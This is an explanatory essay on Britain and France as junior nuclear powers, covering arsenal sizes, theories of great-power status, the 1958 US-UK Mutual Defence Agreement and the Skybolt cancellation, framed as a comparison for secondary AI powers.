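# Britain and France as junior nuclear powers, and the role secondary AI powers could claim

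## What a secondary nuclear power is and what it claims

Britain and France are the junior members of a group of five recognised nuclear powers. Britain first tested a nuclear weapon in 1952 and France in 1960, and both have kept nuclear forces ever since, though far smaller ones than those of the United States and Russia (until 1991 the Soviet Union). The fifth member is China, which first tested in 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limits the legal status of nuclear-weapon state to countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and only these five had. They are also the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, and diplomats call them the P5.

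A state in the British or French position can be called a junior custodian, meaning that it shares the recognised right to hold a dangerous technology but ranks well below the leading holders in capability. A similar position may be emerging in artificial intelligence, where the United Kingdom and the European Union have real capacity but trail the United States and China by a long way. Whether these secondary AI powers can learn anything from the nuclear record depends on what Britain and France gained from their rank and how much of that gain they owed to nuclear weapons.

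### The size of the gap

Most nuclear-armed governments keep the size of their arsenals secret, so the public figures are estimates. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the following numbers for January 2026. The military stockpile consists of warheads that the armed forces could use, whether deployed or in storage. The last column adds retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

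| State | First test | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| Britain | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |

Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads. Britain and France together hold 515, roughly 5 per cent, which is fewer than China has alone. The British stockpile is about a sixteenth the size of the American one. China's arsenal is growing faster than any other, but SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) points out that even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of either leading stockpile. The ranking changes somewhat for deployed warheads, because China keeps most of its warheads in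 storage while France keeps nearly all of its warheads with operational forces. Of Britain's 120 deployed warheads, about 40 are at sea at any given time, on a single submarine.

These figures are getting harder to check. In 2021 the British government raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260 and stopped publishing numbers. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and stop disclosing its size. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a tally that the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, gives the same totals for 2026, with significant uncertainty. Largely the same people compile both sets of figures, so the match is not an independent check. Still, an error of a few dozen warheads would hardly change the gap between the top two and the rest.

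Four states outside the recognised group also have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that India has about 190 warheads, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60. India's arsenal is much closer in size to Britain's than Britain's is to China's, so size alone cannot explain why Britain has the recognised rank and India does not.

### Two accounts of great-power rank

Scholars of international relations disagree about what makes a state a great power, and Morris's *How Great is Britain?* sets out the two main positions. Realists, who explain world politics chiefly by material power, judge whether a state is a great power by its capabilities. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known realist theorist, warned that economic, military and other strengths cannot be weighed separately, but he still ranked states by them. Under John Mearsheimer's more exact threshold, a great power must be able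 to put up a fight in an all-out conventional war against the world's strongest state.

Even a small nuclear force can do terrible damage to a large country. The French general Pierre Gallois concluded that any state with nuclear weapons is militarily self-sufficient, and therefore a great power. Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar who taught in Britain, thought this untenable. In *Inconsistent Objectives* (Bull, 1963), a magazine article on British nuclear policy, he argued that deterring a great power takes an economic and technological base strong enough to sustain a long arms race, not just having the weapon at one moment. He added that Britain had never been self-sufficient in Gallois's sense.

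Bull (1977) later gave his own answer in the chapter *The Great Powers and International Order*, where he asked what great powers are and what part they play in keeping order among states. His definition, which Morris adopts, has three conditions. A great power belongs to a group of states of comparable power, it is in the front rank of military strength, and other states, as well as its own leaders and people, recognise it as having "certain special rights and duties".

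In Bull's account, a great power needs recognition as well as strength. He held that Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany, though strong enough, were not properly speaking great powers, because neither their own leaders nor anyone else regarded them as having the rights and duties of a great power. He described great powers as custodians or trustees of international society's interests, who ought to adjust their policies to preserve the balance of power, control crises and limit wars. He did not consider them altruists, since the order they look after is the one they prefer. By 1980 he was calling the United States and the Soviet Union "the great irresponsibles".

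Waltz also accepted that the most capable states take on special responsibilities, but he thought they do so when it is worth their while. For Bull, the duty is part of what being a great power means. This disagreement matters most for a state in decline. Waltz's view implies that a state that loses the capability should in time lose the role. For Bull, the role also depends on other states, which may go on treating a weakened state as a great power or refuse to accept a strong one.

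### Special responsibilities

Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues (2012), in *Nuclear proliferation*, examine this disagreement in the case that should favor Waltz most, since nuclear weapons are about as material as power gets. Their central concept is special responsibilities, the duties and matching privileges that international society assigns to only some states. This arrangement helps governments cope with the fact that states are equal in law but very unequal in power. A strong state cannot acquire special responsibilities just by announcing them, because the states affected have to accept the claim. Bukovansky and colleagues base their argument on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states agreed to go without the nuclear weapons that five states kept.

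It is less clear who has these responsibilities than the legal category suggests. *The Nuclear Responsibilities Primer* (Spilman, Cervasio and colleagues, 2024) surveys the language of responsibility in governments' public statements at the treaty's review meetings between 2000 and 2023. Speakers typically assigned special responsibilities to the United States and Russia, to the whole P5, or to allies protected by another state's nuclear weapons. At the 2022 review conference, South Korea addressed the P5. The European Union noted that all five have a duty to disarm, but placed the special responsibility on the two states with the largest arsenals.

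As a member of the European Union, France stood behind a statement that put the heavier burden of disarmament on states with larger arsenals. Seven months earlier it had joined the other four nuclear-weapon states in declaring that avoiding war among themselves and reducing strategic risks were their "foremost responsibilities". The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a state with 290 warheads can reasonably hold that those with thousands should cut first. But together they allow a junior nuclear power to claim a role in managing nuclear danger while placing the main responsibility for disarmament on larger powers.

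### Rank without the matching strength

Britain and France are a hard case for both accounts. It is hard to see how either qualifies by Mearsheimer's standard, and a realist would probably treat their rank as left over from when they were stronger. Morris quotes the older theorist Martin Wight on the tendency of formal recognition to lag behind the growth or decay of power. By Bull's standard, they have the recognition but look weak on front-rank strength. As late as 1944, the subtitle of *The Super Powers*, a book by the American scholar W. T. R. Fox, named the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. By January 1963, Bull was writing of Britain's claim to stand among "the foremost of the second-class powers", with nuclear status as one of the few remaining supports for even that.

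Morris, writing soon after Britain's 2010 election, thinks people have exaggerated the country's decline. Britain then had the world's sixth-largest economy, and its governments still acted as though power brought special responsibilities. He acknowledges that he does not examine what other states expect of Britain, which is half of Bull's third condition. The question remains open among historians too. Brendan Simms, in a recent interview with Sam Olsen, counted Britain among four surviving great powers and said that France no longer operates as a fully independent one, partly because of the European Union. His ranking was plainly not based on warhead numbers, since France has more than Britain.

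The test-ban treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground, ranked Britain with two much stronger nuclear powers by giving all three a veto over amendments. *Bombs and Balances* (Bull 1963) counts 259 tests by the United States up to then, 126 by the Soviet Union and 21 by Britain. France, which had already exploded its own bomb, stayed outside the treaty and had no such veto.

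The veto on the Security Council is a much bigger privilege, and it predates the bomb, though people often assume that the two came together. Delegates signed the United Nations Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test. The permanent seats went to the leading states on the winning side of the war. Morris describes a bargain in which they enjoyed privileges and in return bore the main responsibility for keeping the peace. President Roosevelt said that power "must be linked with responsibility". Britain had held its seat for seven years when it first tested a weapon, and France for nearly fifteen. The government in Beijing tested one in 1964 but took over China's seat from the government in Taiwan only in 1971.

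A permanent seat on the UN Security Council may well have been a reason for building the bomb rather than a result of having it. *Nuclear Weapons and Deterrence in an Embedded Pluralist Order* presents the British, French and Chinese programmes as attempts to strengthen a claim to great-power status and a place among the five permanent members. That motive is believable, above all for Britain and France, which were losing their empires, but it was not the only one. Hoell (2026), in *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking*, lists deterrence, status and influence on America as Britain's reasons, and emphasises autonomy for France. The chapter on the pluralist order also attributes the exclusion of Germany and Japan from the top rank partly to their lack of nuclear weapons. This cannot explain their exclusion in 1945, since they were the defeated enemies and no permanent member had a bomb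 when the UN Charter was signed. It could at most help to explain why they were not admitted later.

### Two meanings of independence

British and French leaders both call their nuclear forces independent, but the word can mean two things. A state has operational independence if it can fire a weapon on its own decision, whoever supplied the parts. It has procurement independence if it can design, build and maintain the weapon without another state's supplies or consent.

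Britain controls the firing of its Trident submarine-launched missiles but relies on American technology and support. Only the Prime Minister can authorise firing, even as part of a NATO response, as the minister Lord Coaker told Parliament in March 2025 in an answer reproduced in UK Defence Journal's *UK government affirms independence of nuclear deterrent*. The missiles are American, and Britain has bought the right to 58 of them from a pool it shares with the US Navy, according to Kristensen and Korda. Its warhead is a modified version of an American design. Chatham House's *The UK's nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) notes that the system also depends on the United States for maintenance. This cooperation dates back to a 1958 agreement.

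Both descriptions are accurate because they concern different periods. UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent* distinguishes the immediate ability to launch from long-term reliance on American technology and logistics, and notes that people regularly confuse the two. If the United States withdrew its help tomorrow, a British submarine on patrol could still fire, but Britain might not be able to keep the force working for years afterwards. For this reason, the physicist Norman Dombey considers the official language misleading. In *Britain's Nuclear Subservience*, he objects that party leaders still speak of an "independent nuclear deterrent" while Britain rents its missiles from the United States.

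Bull drew much the same distinction in 1963, between a force that a state controls and a force that it also develops and produces. He thought neither country could have a deterrent that was both effective and independent, and that Britain's policy gave up independence while France's gave up effectiveness. His judgment of France no longer holds if four missile submarines and some 290 warheads count as effective. Parliament still debates whether Britain's deterrent is independent.

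### Four questions for each case

Four questions help to show what a junior custodian's position depends on: how the state obtained it, who could have kept the state out, what the state gained from it, and how the state justified it to others. They apply equally to a nuclear arsenal, a national institute that tests AI models, and a body of AI regulation.

A state can become a secondary power by building the technology, by buying it, or by already being included when others write the rules, as Britain and France were in 1945. A different party can block each route. For example, a supplier can cancel a missile, and signatories can write a treaty that excludes latecomers, as France and China suspected the test-ban powers of doing in 1963.

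What Britain and France gained from their place is the hardest of the four to establish, because nobody can observe how either country would have fared without the bomb. Bull was sceptical about the military gain. He conceded that Britain could add nothing significant to a war that the United States fought at full strength, so the only sound case for a British force was as insurance in case American support failed to arrive. He was more impressed by the political gain, and warned that giving up the weapons would tend to reduce Britain to a spectator. Evidence for one of these gains is not evidence for the other.

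The nuclear powers have to justify their privilege to states that do not share it. Bull wrote in *Bombs and Balances* that they could always reply that any order must be somebody's order and that any order is better than none, but he did not expect this to convince the states they excluded. He thought "nuclear self-denial" was more promising. The nuclear powers would draw as little advantage as possible from their weapons, so that the line between states with them and states without them mattered less. But he doubted that a state with overwhelming power could ever keep that power from affecting its dealings with others. Self-denial is also difficult for a junior nuclear power because the less it gains from its weapons, the harder it is to justify their cost at home, even though they become easier to justify to other states.

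## The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement between Britain and America

The Mutual Defence Agreement is the treaty under which Britain and the United States share information about nuclear weapons and supply each other with materials and parts for them. The two governments signed it on 3 July 1958, and it remains in force. The U.S. Department of Energy, in *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), describes it as the most comprehensive agreement of its kind that the United States has with any country.

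The 1958 agreement was Britain's second nuclear partnership with the Americans. The first began during the Second World War and collapsed in 1946, and Britain spent the next twelve years trying to restore it. By then Britain had built atomic bombs without American help and tested hydrogen bombs.

### How Britain lost American help

In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at Birmingham University, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make an extremely powerful bomb. A group of senior scientists known as the Maud Committee spent a year testing the idea and reported in July 1941 on how to build such a weapon. By September, Churchill and the chiefs of staff had accepted its advice. This made Britain the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*.

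The Maud report also helped American scientists persuade President Roosevelt to fund their own programme. Roosevelt then suggested to Churchill that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. The British thought they were ahead and showed little interest. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned him that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to everyone else. Cherwell said he did not want to be at the mercy of even a neighbour he trusted.

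Within a year Britain had lost its lead. It could not spare the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot enrichment plant, while the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, called the early British research "a dwindling asset". The Americans had now become reluctant to form a joint venture. They were doing about ten times as much work as the British, Hoell notes, and expected the complications of a partnership to slow them down.

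Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. The two countries agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb, most of it in the United States, and never to use the bomb against each other. Each also needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass information to anyone else, which gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb. In return, Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain might draw from atomic energy after the war.

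A year later, at Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park in New York, the two leaders initialled a note promising "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes after the defeat of Japan, unless both agreed to end it. Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the note, and when he died in April 1945 it became useless to Britain. The new prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked President Truman several times to continue the cooperation, but Truman cut it back.

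Congress then made most cooperation illegal through the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. The original bill allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. While it was going through Congress, news broke of a Soviet spy network in Canada, and supporters of secrecy gained support. Under the final Act, anyone who passed on "restricted data", whether civilian or military, could face the death penalty. Britain could receive only basic scientific information.

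Britain's wartime rights had depended on a president's secret promises, which Congress had never approved. When a congressional committee began to oversee atomic policy in January 1947, officials had yet to tell it about the consent clause. In the American view, the 1946 law replaced the wartime agreements.

### Building the bomb alone

Britain had begun preparing to build its own bomb before the McMahon Act, which is often given as the reason it did so. In September 1945 officials drew up contingency plans for making plutonium, and that October Attlee announced a nuclear research centre at Harwell. According to Hoell, the British government felt betrayed by the American refusal to share nuclear information but had wanted its own bomb all along.

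Attlee's government formally decided to build an atomic bomb at a secret meeting in January 1947, without the main economic ministers present. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin said "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and argued that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly".

Britain still wanted American information, and in January 1948 it gave up its veto to get some. Under an arrangement known as the modus vivendi, the Quebec Agreement lapsed and the United States took all the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo for two years. Britain had previously received half. In return, the British got technical exchanges in nine areas, including health and safety, reactor design and detecting distant nuclear explosions, but none that covered how to make a weapon.

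The first Soviet test, in August 1949, ended the American monopoly, and Britain pressed again for full collaboration. Then in February 1950 Klaus Fuchs, head of theoretical physics at Harwell, turned out to have passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos. Talks with the British went into what Secretary of State Dean Acheson called a "deep freezer". The following year Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington, defected to Moscow.

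The loss of the veto mattered more from 1948, when the United States began basing bombers in Britain with no agreed rule about when they could be used. During the Korean War, Attlee flew to Washington for reassurance about the atomic bomb. Truman was ready to promise to get British consent before using it, but Acheson talked him out of the promise.

Britain exploded its first atomic device, a plutonium bomb, on 3 October 1952. Within a month the United States had tested a thermonuclear device, which uses a fission explosion to set off fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful. The Soviet Union followed in August 1953. Britain had only just caught up with the weapons of 1945 and was behind again. In July 1954 Churchill's government decided to build a hydrogen bomb.

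### What Britain wanted the weapons for

Churchill, back in office since 1951, explained his reasons to Parliament in 1955. He did not think Britain could have much influence over American policy, "wise or unwise", while it depended so heavily on American protection. He also argued that unless Britain contributed its own force, it could not be sure the Americans would give priority in the first hours of a war to the targets that threatened Britain most.

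Harold Macmillan, then his defence minister, made the same two points on 2 March 1955. He told the House of Commons that leaving the deterrent to the Americans "surrenders our power to influence American policy" and deprives Britain of any say over targets. Other ministers and opponents added that American protection might not last. In April 1957 Macmillan's own defence minister, Duncan Sandys, asked whether every future administration would see things the same way once the United States had missiles with a range of 5,000 miles and no longer needed bombers in Britain.

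Some evidence suggests that the weapons gave Britain a say over targets. For years the British had known almost nothing about American plans for an air war that would be launched partly from British territory. In the summer of 1956, as British nuclear bombers were coming into service, the US Air Force decided to share some of its targeting plans with the Royal Air Force. Evidence that the weapons influenced American policy as a whole is harder to find. A few months later, the United States opposed the Anglo-French attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal, and Britain's bomb made no visible difference.

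### The return of American help

American law had already loosened a little. Eisenhower (1954), in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, explained that the new Act would give allies the data they needed to train with atomic weapons, defend against them and assess an enemy's capabilities. But it still barred sharing important information about how to design or make the nuclear components of a weapon.

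The remaining barriers fell in little more than a year, and the order of events matters to the later argument over why. In March 1957 Eisenhower met Macmillan, by then prime minister, in Bermuda and agreed to make some guided missiles available to British forces. On 15 May and 19 June Britain tested its first thermonuclear designs over the Pacific. They yielded about 0.3 and 0.2 megatons, well short of what the scientists had hoped for. (A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.)

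On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. Within days Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower, asking "What are we going to do about these Russians?" and proposing that the two countries pool their efforts. In the same week a reactor that made plutonium for British weapons caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England. Macmillan played down the danger, and his diary shows that he feared a full account would alarm Congress and end his chance of winning American cooperation.

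Macmillan was in Washington before the end of the month. He and Eisenhower issued a Declaration of Common Purpose, and Eisenhower undertook to ask Congress to change the law. Macmillan called this "the great prize". Britain achieved its first thermonuclear explosion of more than a megaton only afterwards, on 8 November. A larger one followed in April 1958, while Congress was considering the bill.

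### The "substantial progress" rule

Congress agreed to share weapon secrets, but only with countries that already knew a good deal. Lowry (2018) reports that the House of Representatives added this restriction when it passed the bill on 19 June 1958. Eisenhower signed the result on 2 July, one day before the agreement with Britain. The text of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 85-479* (1958) covers weapon parts and nuclear materials. The rule for information is in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* and the section that follows it. Together they set these conditions:

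| American help to another country | Condition on that country's own weapons work |
|---|---|
| Information on weapon design and manufacture | "Substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons |
| Non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons | "Substantial progress" |
| Nuclear material for use in weapons | "Substantial progress" |
| Non-nuclear parts of the wider weapon system | None, but the parts must not contribute significantly to its ability to make weapons |
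| Military reactors and their fuel | None |
| Information for defence planning, training and delivery systems | None |

In every case the president also had to determine that the exchange would promote the common defence and not put it at unreasonable risk. The United States could share weapon information and weapon material only if the other country needed them to improve its own weapons.

The statute does not define "substantial progress", but the congressional committee responsible for the bill explained in its report that a country had to be able to make a variety of weapons with its own laboratories, factories, test site and trained staff. Theoretical knowledge and a few test explosions would not be enough. In 1958 Britain was the only American ally that could do this. The rule allowed Congress to help Britain without helping any other ally to become a nuclear power. It also meant an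 ally had to pay for the hardest and most expensive part of a weapons programme before getting any help with weapons.

A successful nuclear test did not guarantee an ally American help with its weapons. France exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and in July 1961 it signed an agreement with the United States under the same law. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France* (1961) contains the text. President Kennedy told Congress that the agreement was essentially the same as earlier ones with other NATO allies. Those allies were West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey, Greece and Italy, and none of them had a nuclear weapon. France could receive information for planning and training, but no weapon parts, no nuclear material and nothing that would significantly help it to design or make bombs. Either Washington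 did not think that France had made substantial progress, or it preferred not to help. Both explanations are consistent with the law, which allows a president to cooperate with a qualified ally but does not require it.

### What the agreement contains

The agreement takes up only eight pages in the UK Government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958). It begins by stating that both countries "have made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". This wording comes from the American statute, and it put on record that Britain had met the statute's requirement.

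Article II covers the exchange of information. Under its first part, the two governments jointly decide what they need to exchange about defence plans, training, the assessment of enemy capabilities, delivery systems and military reactors. Under its second part, which covers the weapons themselves, the country that holds the information decides, after consulting the other, whether sharing it is necessary to improve the other's ability to design, develop and make weapons.

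Article III allowed Britain to buy one complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine, with spare parts, the information needed to build more, and enriched uranium fuel for ten years. Britain had to accept all liability for any accident once the plant had left the United States.

Under Article V, neither country may transfer an atomic weapon to the other. The definition of a weapon excludes the means of transporting it if the two can be separated, so a missile without its warhead does not count. This later allowed the United States to sell Britain Polaris and Trident missiles under separate arrangements. Under Article VII, neither country may pass what it receives to a third country without the other's permission, so Britain could not share American secrets with France or any other European partner unless Washington agreed.

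The agreement also did not restore the veto that Britain had held under the Quebec Agreement. In November 1957, during the negotiations, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said publicly that no other government could veto the American use of nuclear weapons. In June 1958 Macmillan and Eisenhower initialled a new understanding about the use of American bases in Britain, but neither government has published it.

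The original agreement did not cover the transfer of weapon parts or nuclear material for weapons. An amendment of May 1959 added both in a new Article III bis. The materials transferred under the agreement include plutonium, highly enriched uranium and tritium, a form of hydrogen used to increase a weapon's yield, according to *US-UK nuclear weapons collaboration under the Mutual Defence Agreement* (Chamberlain, Butler and Andrews, 2004), a critical study for the British American Security Information Council, a research group.

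### The renewals and the end of the expiry date

Unlike the rest of the agreement, the transfers under Article III bis had an end date, which the two governments had to keep extending. According to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's briefing *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2018), they came to do this every ten years, and each extension had to go before Parliament. Parliament made little use of the opportunity. Chamberlain and colleagues record that ministers tried to avoid any debate on the 1994 renewal, and that the House of Commons eventually debated it between 1.56 and 3.15 in the morning.

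On 25 July 2024 the two governments agreed to remove the end date. *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), a note by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, identifies this as the key change. The UK Government's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024) deletes the words "prior to December 31, 2024" throughout Article III bis. The amendment also makes the propulsion terms reciprocal, so that Britain could in principle supply reactor technology to the US Navy, and replaces Britain's liability for accidents with a waiver of claims by whichever country receives the equipment.

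The change also removed Parliament's regular occasion to review the agreement. The Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact* reports that seven members of Parliament asked for a debate because they believed the extension broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of the House of Lords questioned officials about it on 8 October 2024, as recorded in the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024). Joe Pitt-Rashid, the Ministry of Defence's director of nuclear strategy, had described many of the amendments as "housekeeping". Lord Boateng asked whether the word suited the removal of a scrutiny procedure, and Pitt-Rashid withdrew it.

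An agreement without an expiry date is harder to end by neglect, but it does not guarantee supply. The 1958 text said the American government "will authorize" the sale of a propulsion plant, whereas the 2024 text says the supplying country "may" do so, on terms acceptable to it. The supplier also still decides whether the other country needs a given piece of weapon information.

### What each side gained

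Britain was clearly benefiting from the agreement within weeks. By the end of September 1958, weapon scientists from the two countries had met twice, and the Americans had described nine of their weapons. Britain soon chose to make its own version of one of these, the Mark 28 warhead, for its bombers instead of using the designs it had tested in the Pacific. The agreement also meant that Britain needed fewer tests of its own and had a submarine reactor years before it could have developed one.

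Nobody has put a reliable figure on the savings. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* claims that cooperation has allowed Britain to "significantly reduce costs". When the Lords committee asked for a number, Pitt-Rashid could not give one, because the savings are the cost of everything Britain did not have to do. He accepted that more materials and goods flow into Britain than out.

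The Americans also gained from the exchange, though less than the British. In 1958 American weapon designers were surprised by how much the British knew about boosting, which means adding a little fusion fuel to a fission bomb to raise its yield. Eric Younson, a member of the British delegation, recalled that the Americans called a recess after the British had presented their work. American officials had also hoped to learn about Britain's civil power reactors, though the British wanted royalties for those.

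Today the main American benefit is probably a second opinion. Very few people can do this work, and Pitt-Rashid told the committee that each country's scientists bring a fresh view to the other's problems. The exchange now runs mainly between the Atomic Weapons Establishment at Aldermaston and three American laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, according to a 2023 description by Los Alamos. Chamberlain and colleagues found that 313 people from Aldermaston visited the United States under the agreement in 2002, while 485 people visited Aldermaston, though these figures don't show which side learned more. Pitt-Rashid added that the United States also values having Britain as a nuclear-armed ally, which is close to what Churchill had hoped for in 1955.

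### Reward for achievement or start of dependence

Historians disagree about what the agreement meant for Britain. One view is that Britain earned it. Michael Quinlan, a former senior defence official, held that American help returned once Britain "had demonstrated independent competence", and Hoell follows him. British officials still hold this view. Pitt-Rashid told the Lords that the agreement rests on Britain's status as an independent nuclear power, and noted that it was signed shortly after a successful thermonuclear test.

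Norman Dombey and the naval historian Eric Grove challenged this in a 1992 article, *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*. They argued that the bombs Britain tested in the spring of 1957 were not true hydrogen bombs, and that Britain had got American designs by pretending to be further ahead than it was. Later research has contradicted the first claim. The devices of May and June 1957 were thermonuclear, though disappointing, and the tests of November 1957 and April 1958 left little doubt. Younson's story of the recess also counts against a bluff, since American experts had the chance to question the British in detail and were impressed.

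British capability was perhaps necessary for American help, but not sufficient. Without it, Britain could not have met the condition that Congress wrote into the law. But Britain had been a nuclear power since 1952 without getting this kind of help, and Eisenhower promised it in October 1957, after the weak British tests and before the strong ones. Sputnik had just made the Americans feel vulnerable, and Brown gives much of the credit to Macmillan's skill in approaching Eisenhower at that moment. Scientists and officials in both countries who had argued for cooperation for years also played a part.

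The critics have a stronger case on dependence. Britain did not need American designs to have a hydrogen bomb, but once it had adopted them it had less reason to maintain a complete programme of its own. In March 1960 the Labour leader Hugh Gaitskell told the Commons that the real case for British nuclear weapons was fear of excessive dependence on the United States, but by then the British programme itself relied on American help.

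The United States could also reduce its help. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* reproduces a September 1987 memo in which British officials told the defence secretary how easily the United States could withdraw its support. They advised that the exchange of information was "very much dependent on a US assessment of UK credibility". They had in mind the period between 1963 and 1971, when British testing lapsed and the Americans withdrew support from everything except basic technology. The substantial progress rule was written as a condition of entry, but in practice Britain had to keep meeting it.

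## The Nassau deal of 1962 and Britain's purchase of American missiles

The 1958 agreement gave Britain American warhead designs, but by 1960 delivering a warhead to its target had become the harder and more expensive part of having a nuclear force. In late 1962 the Americans decided to cancel the only weapon that Britain was counting on to keep its force effective into the 1970s. A few weeks later, in December, Macmillan and President Kennedy met at Nassau, in the Bahamas, and settled terms for Britain to buy American submarine missiles. The missiles on British submarines today come under a later version of that deal.

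### Blue Streak and the bet on Skybolt

In the 1950s the Royal Air Force planned to drop Britain's nuclear bombs from long-range jets called V-bombers. Planners expected Soviet air defences to make them obsolete by about the end of the 1960s. Britain's main answer was Blue Streak, a ballistic missile with a range of about 2,000 nautical miles. But it ran on liquid fuel and would have stood at fixed sites, so the Soviet Union might have destroyed it on the ground.

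According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962), Macmillan gave Kennedy a more domestic reason for cancelling Blue Streak on 19 December 1962. He said that on a small and crowded island the missiles would have had to stand near towns, in view of observers and protesters. Britain had spent about £60 million on Blue Streak when ministers decided to cancel it in February 1960. They had also just dropped a longer-range version of Blue Steel, a British missile for the V-bombers, so Britain had no weapon of its own in development that could replace Blue Streak.

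In March 1960 Macmillan visited President Eisenhower at Camp David and secured the right to buy Skybolt, a ballistic missile the US Air Force was developing to launch from bombers. The Americans would pay for development and charge Britain only for the missiles it bought. In return, Britain let American submarines armed with Polaris missiles use Holy Loch in Scotland. Macmillan said the British had preferred another site, but Holy Loch was harder for "Lord Russell and his friends" to reach, meaning the philosopher Bertrand Russell and other anti-nuclear campaigners. He called the bargain a gentlemen's understanding and did not rely on its written terms.

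Skybolt was in trouble before Britain committed to it. The US Air Force wanted the missile to have a range of 1,000 nautical miles and enter service by 1963, and had listed Britain's V-bombers among the aircraft to carry it. *The Skybolt Air-Launched Ballistic Missile Program* (July 1960), by the President's Science Advisory Committee, recorded that a Defense Department committee doubted anyone could meet these requirements on schedule, if at all. British interest was one of the main reasons the project survived. Britain had cancelled Blue Streak and lacked the other means of delivering warheads that the Americans had.

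### The 1961 directive

Kennedy's administration soon decided not to continue Skybolt just for Britain's sake. A group under Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state, drafted a new NATO policy, which Kennedy approved on 21 April 1961. The State Department's *Policy Directive* called it "desirable" for Britain to give up its nuclear deterrent over the long run. Unless Skybolt was worth developing for American purposes alone, the United States was not to prolong the life of the V-bombers "by this or other means".

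The US government wanted any use of nuclear weapons by its European allies to be subject to American veto and control. It also wanted Britain to join the European Common Market, and not to be held back by hopes of a "special" relation with the United States. A British force that depended on American favours hindered both aims. The directive removed the argument that had helped Skybolt survive under Eisenhower, though it set no date and did not require anyone to press Britain to disarm.

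In October 1961 the Air Force raised its estimate of Skybolt's development cost by more than $100 million, to about $493 million. The first five test launches all failed, according to The National Interest's *The Pressures of Nuclear War Almost Broke the U.S.-UK Alliance*, while the US Navy's Polaris was a success. By November 1962 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was ready to cancel Skybolt.

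Macmillan's government accused the Americans of using the cancellation to force Britain out of the nuclear business, and the Americans replied that their reasons were technical and financial. *The Skybolt Missile Cancellation* (1995) examines this dispute. The American reply is mostly convincing. Experts had doubted the missile before Kennedy took office, and McNamara told the British that he expected only 20 to 30 per cent of Skybolts to work reliably. But he also admitted that the United States would have considered going ahead if it had had no other systems. Britain had no other system, so even a poor missile might have been worth having. The British suspicion was also reasonable, because the directive had already excluded Britain's needs from consideration.

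### Why the cancellation became a crisis

McNamara warned the British in early November that Skybolt might be cancelled. Peter Thorneycroft, the British defence minister, hoped for Polaris instead and expected the Americans to offer it. McNamara was prepared to discuss Polaris but waited for the British to ask. Neither government used the following month to work out a replacement.

On 10 December Kennedy and his advisers discussed what McNamara would offer in London. The White House's *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962) lists three possibilities. Britain could finish Skybolt at its own expense, adapt the American Hound Dog missile, or take part in a multilateral force, in which several NATO countries would share nuclear weapons. McNamara doubted the British would like any of them. He thought Polaris might come up later in the negotiations, on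 condition that the British force became part of a multilateral one.

Secretary of State Dean Rusk worried most about the effect on Britain and leaned towards a major effort to help pay for Skybolt. Kennedy did not want to pay a large share of the cost of developing a weapon that only the British would use. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, suspected that the British might never have bought Skybolt anyway. None of them seems to have expected the reaction that followed. In the House of Commons, the Liberal leader Jo Grimond asked whether the cancellation did not mark "the absolute failure of the policy of the independent deterrent". Acheson had just made matters worse by declaring in a speech at West Point that Britain's separate role in the world was "about played out".

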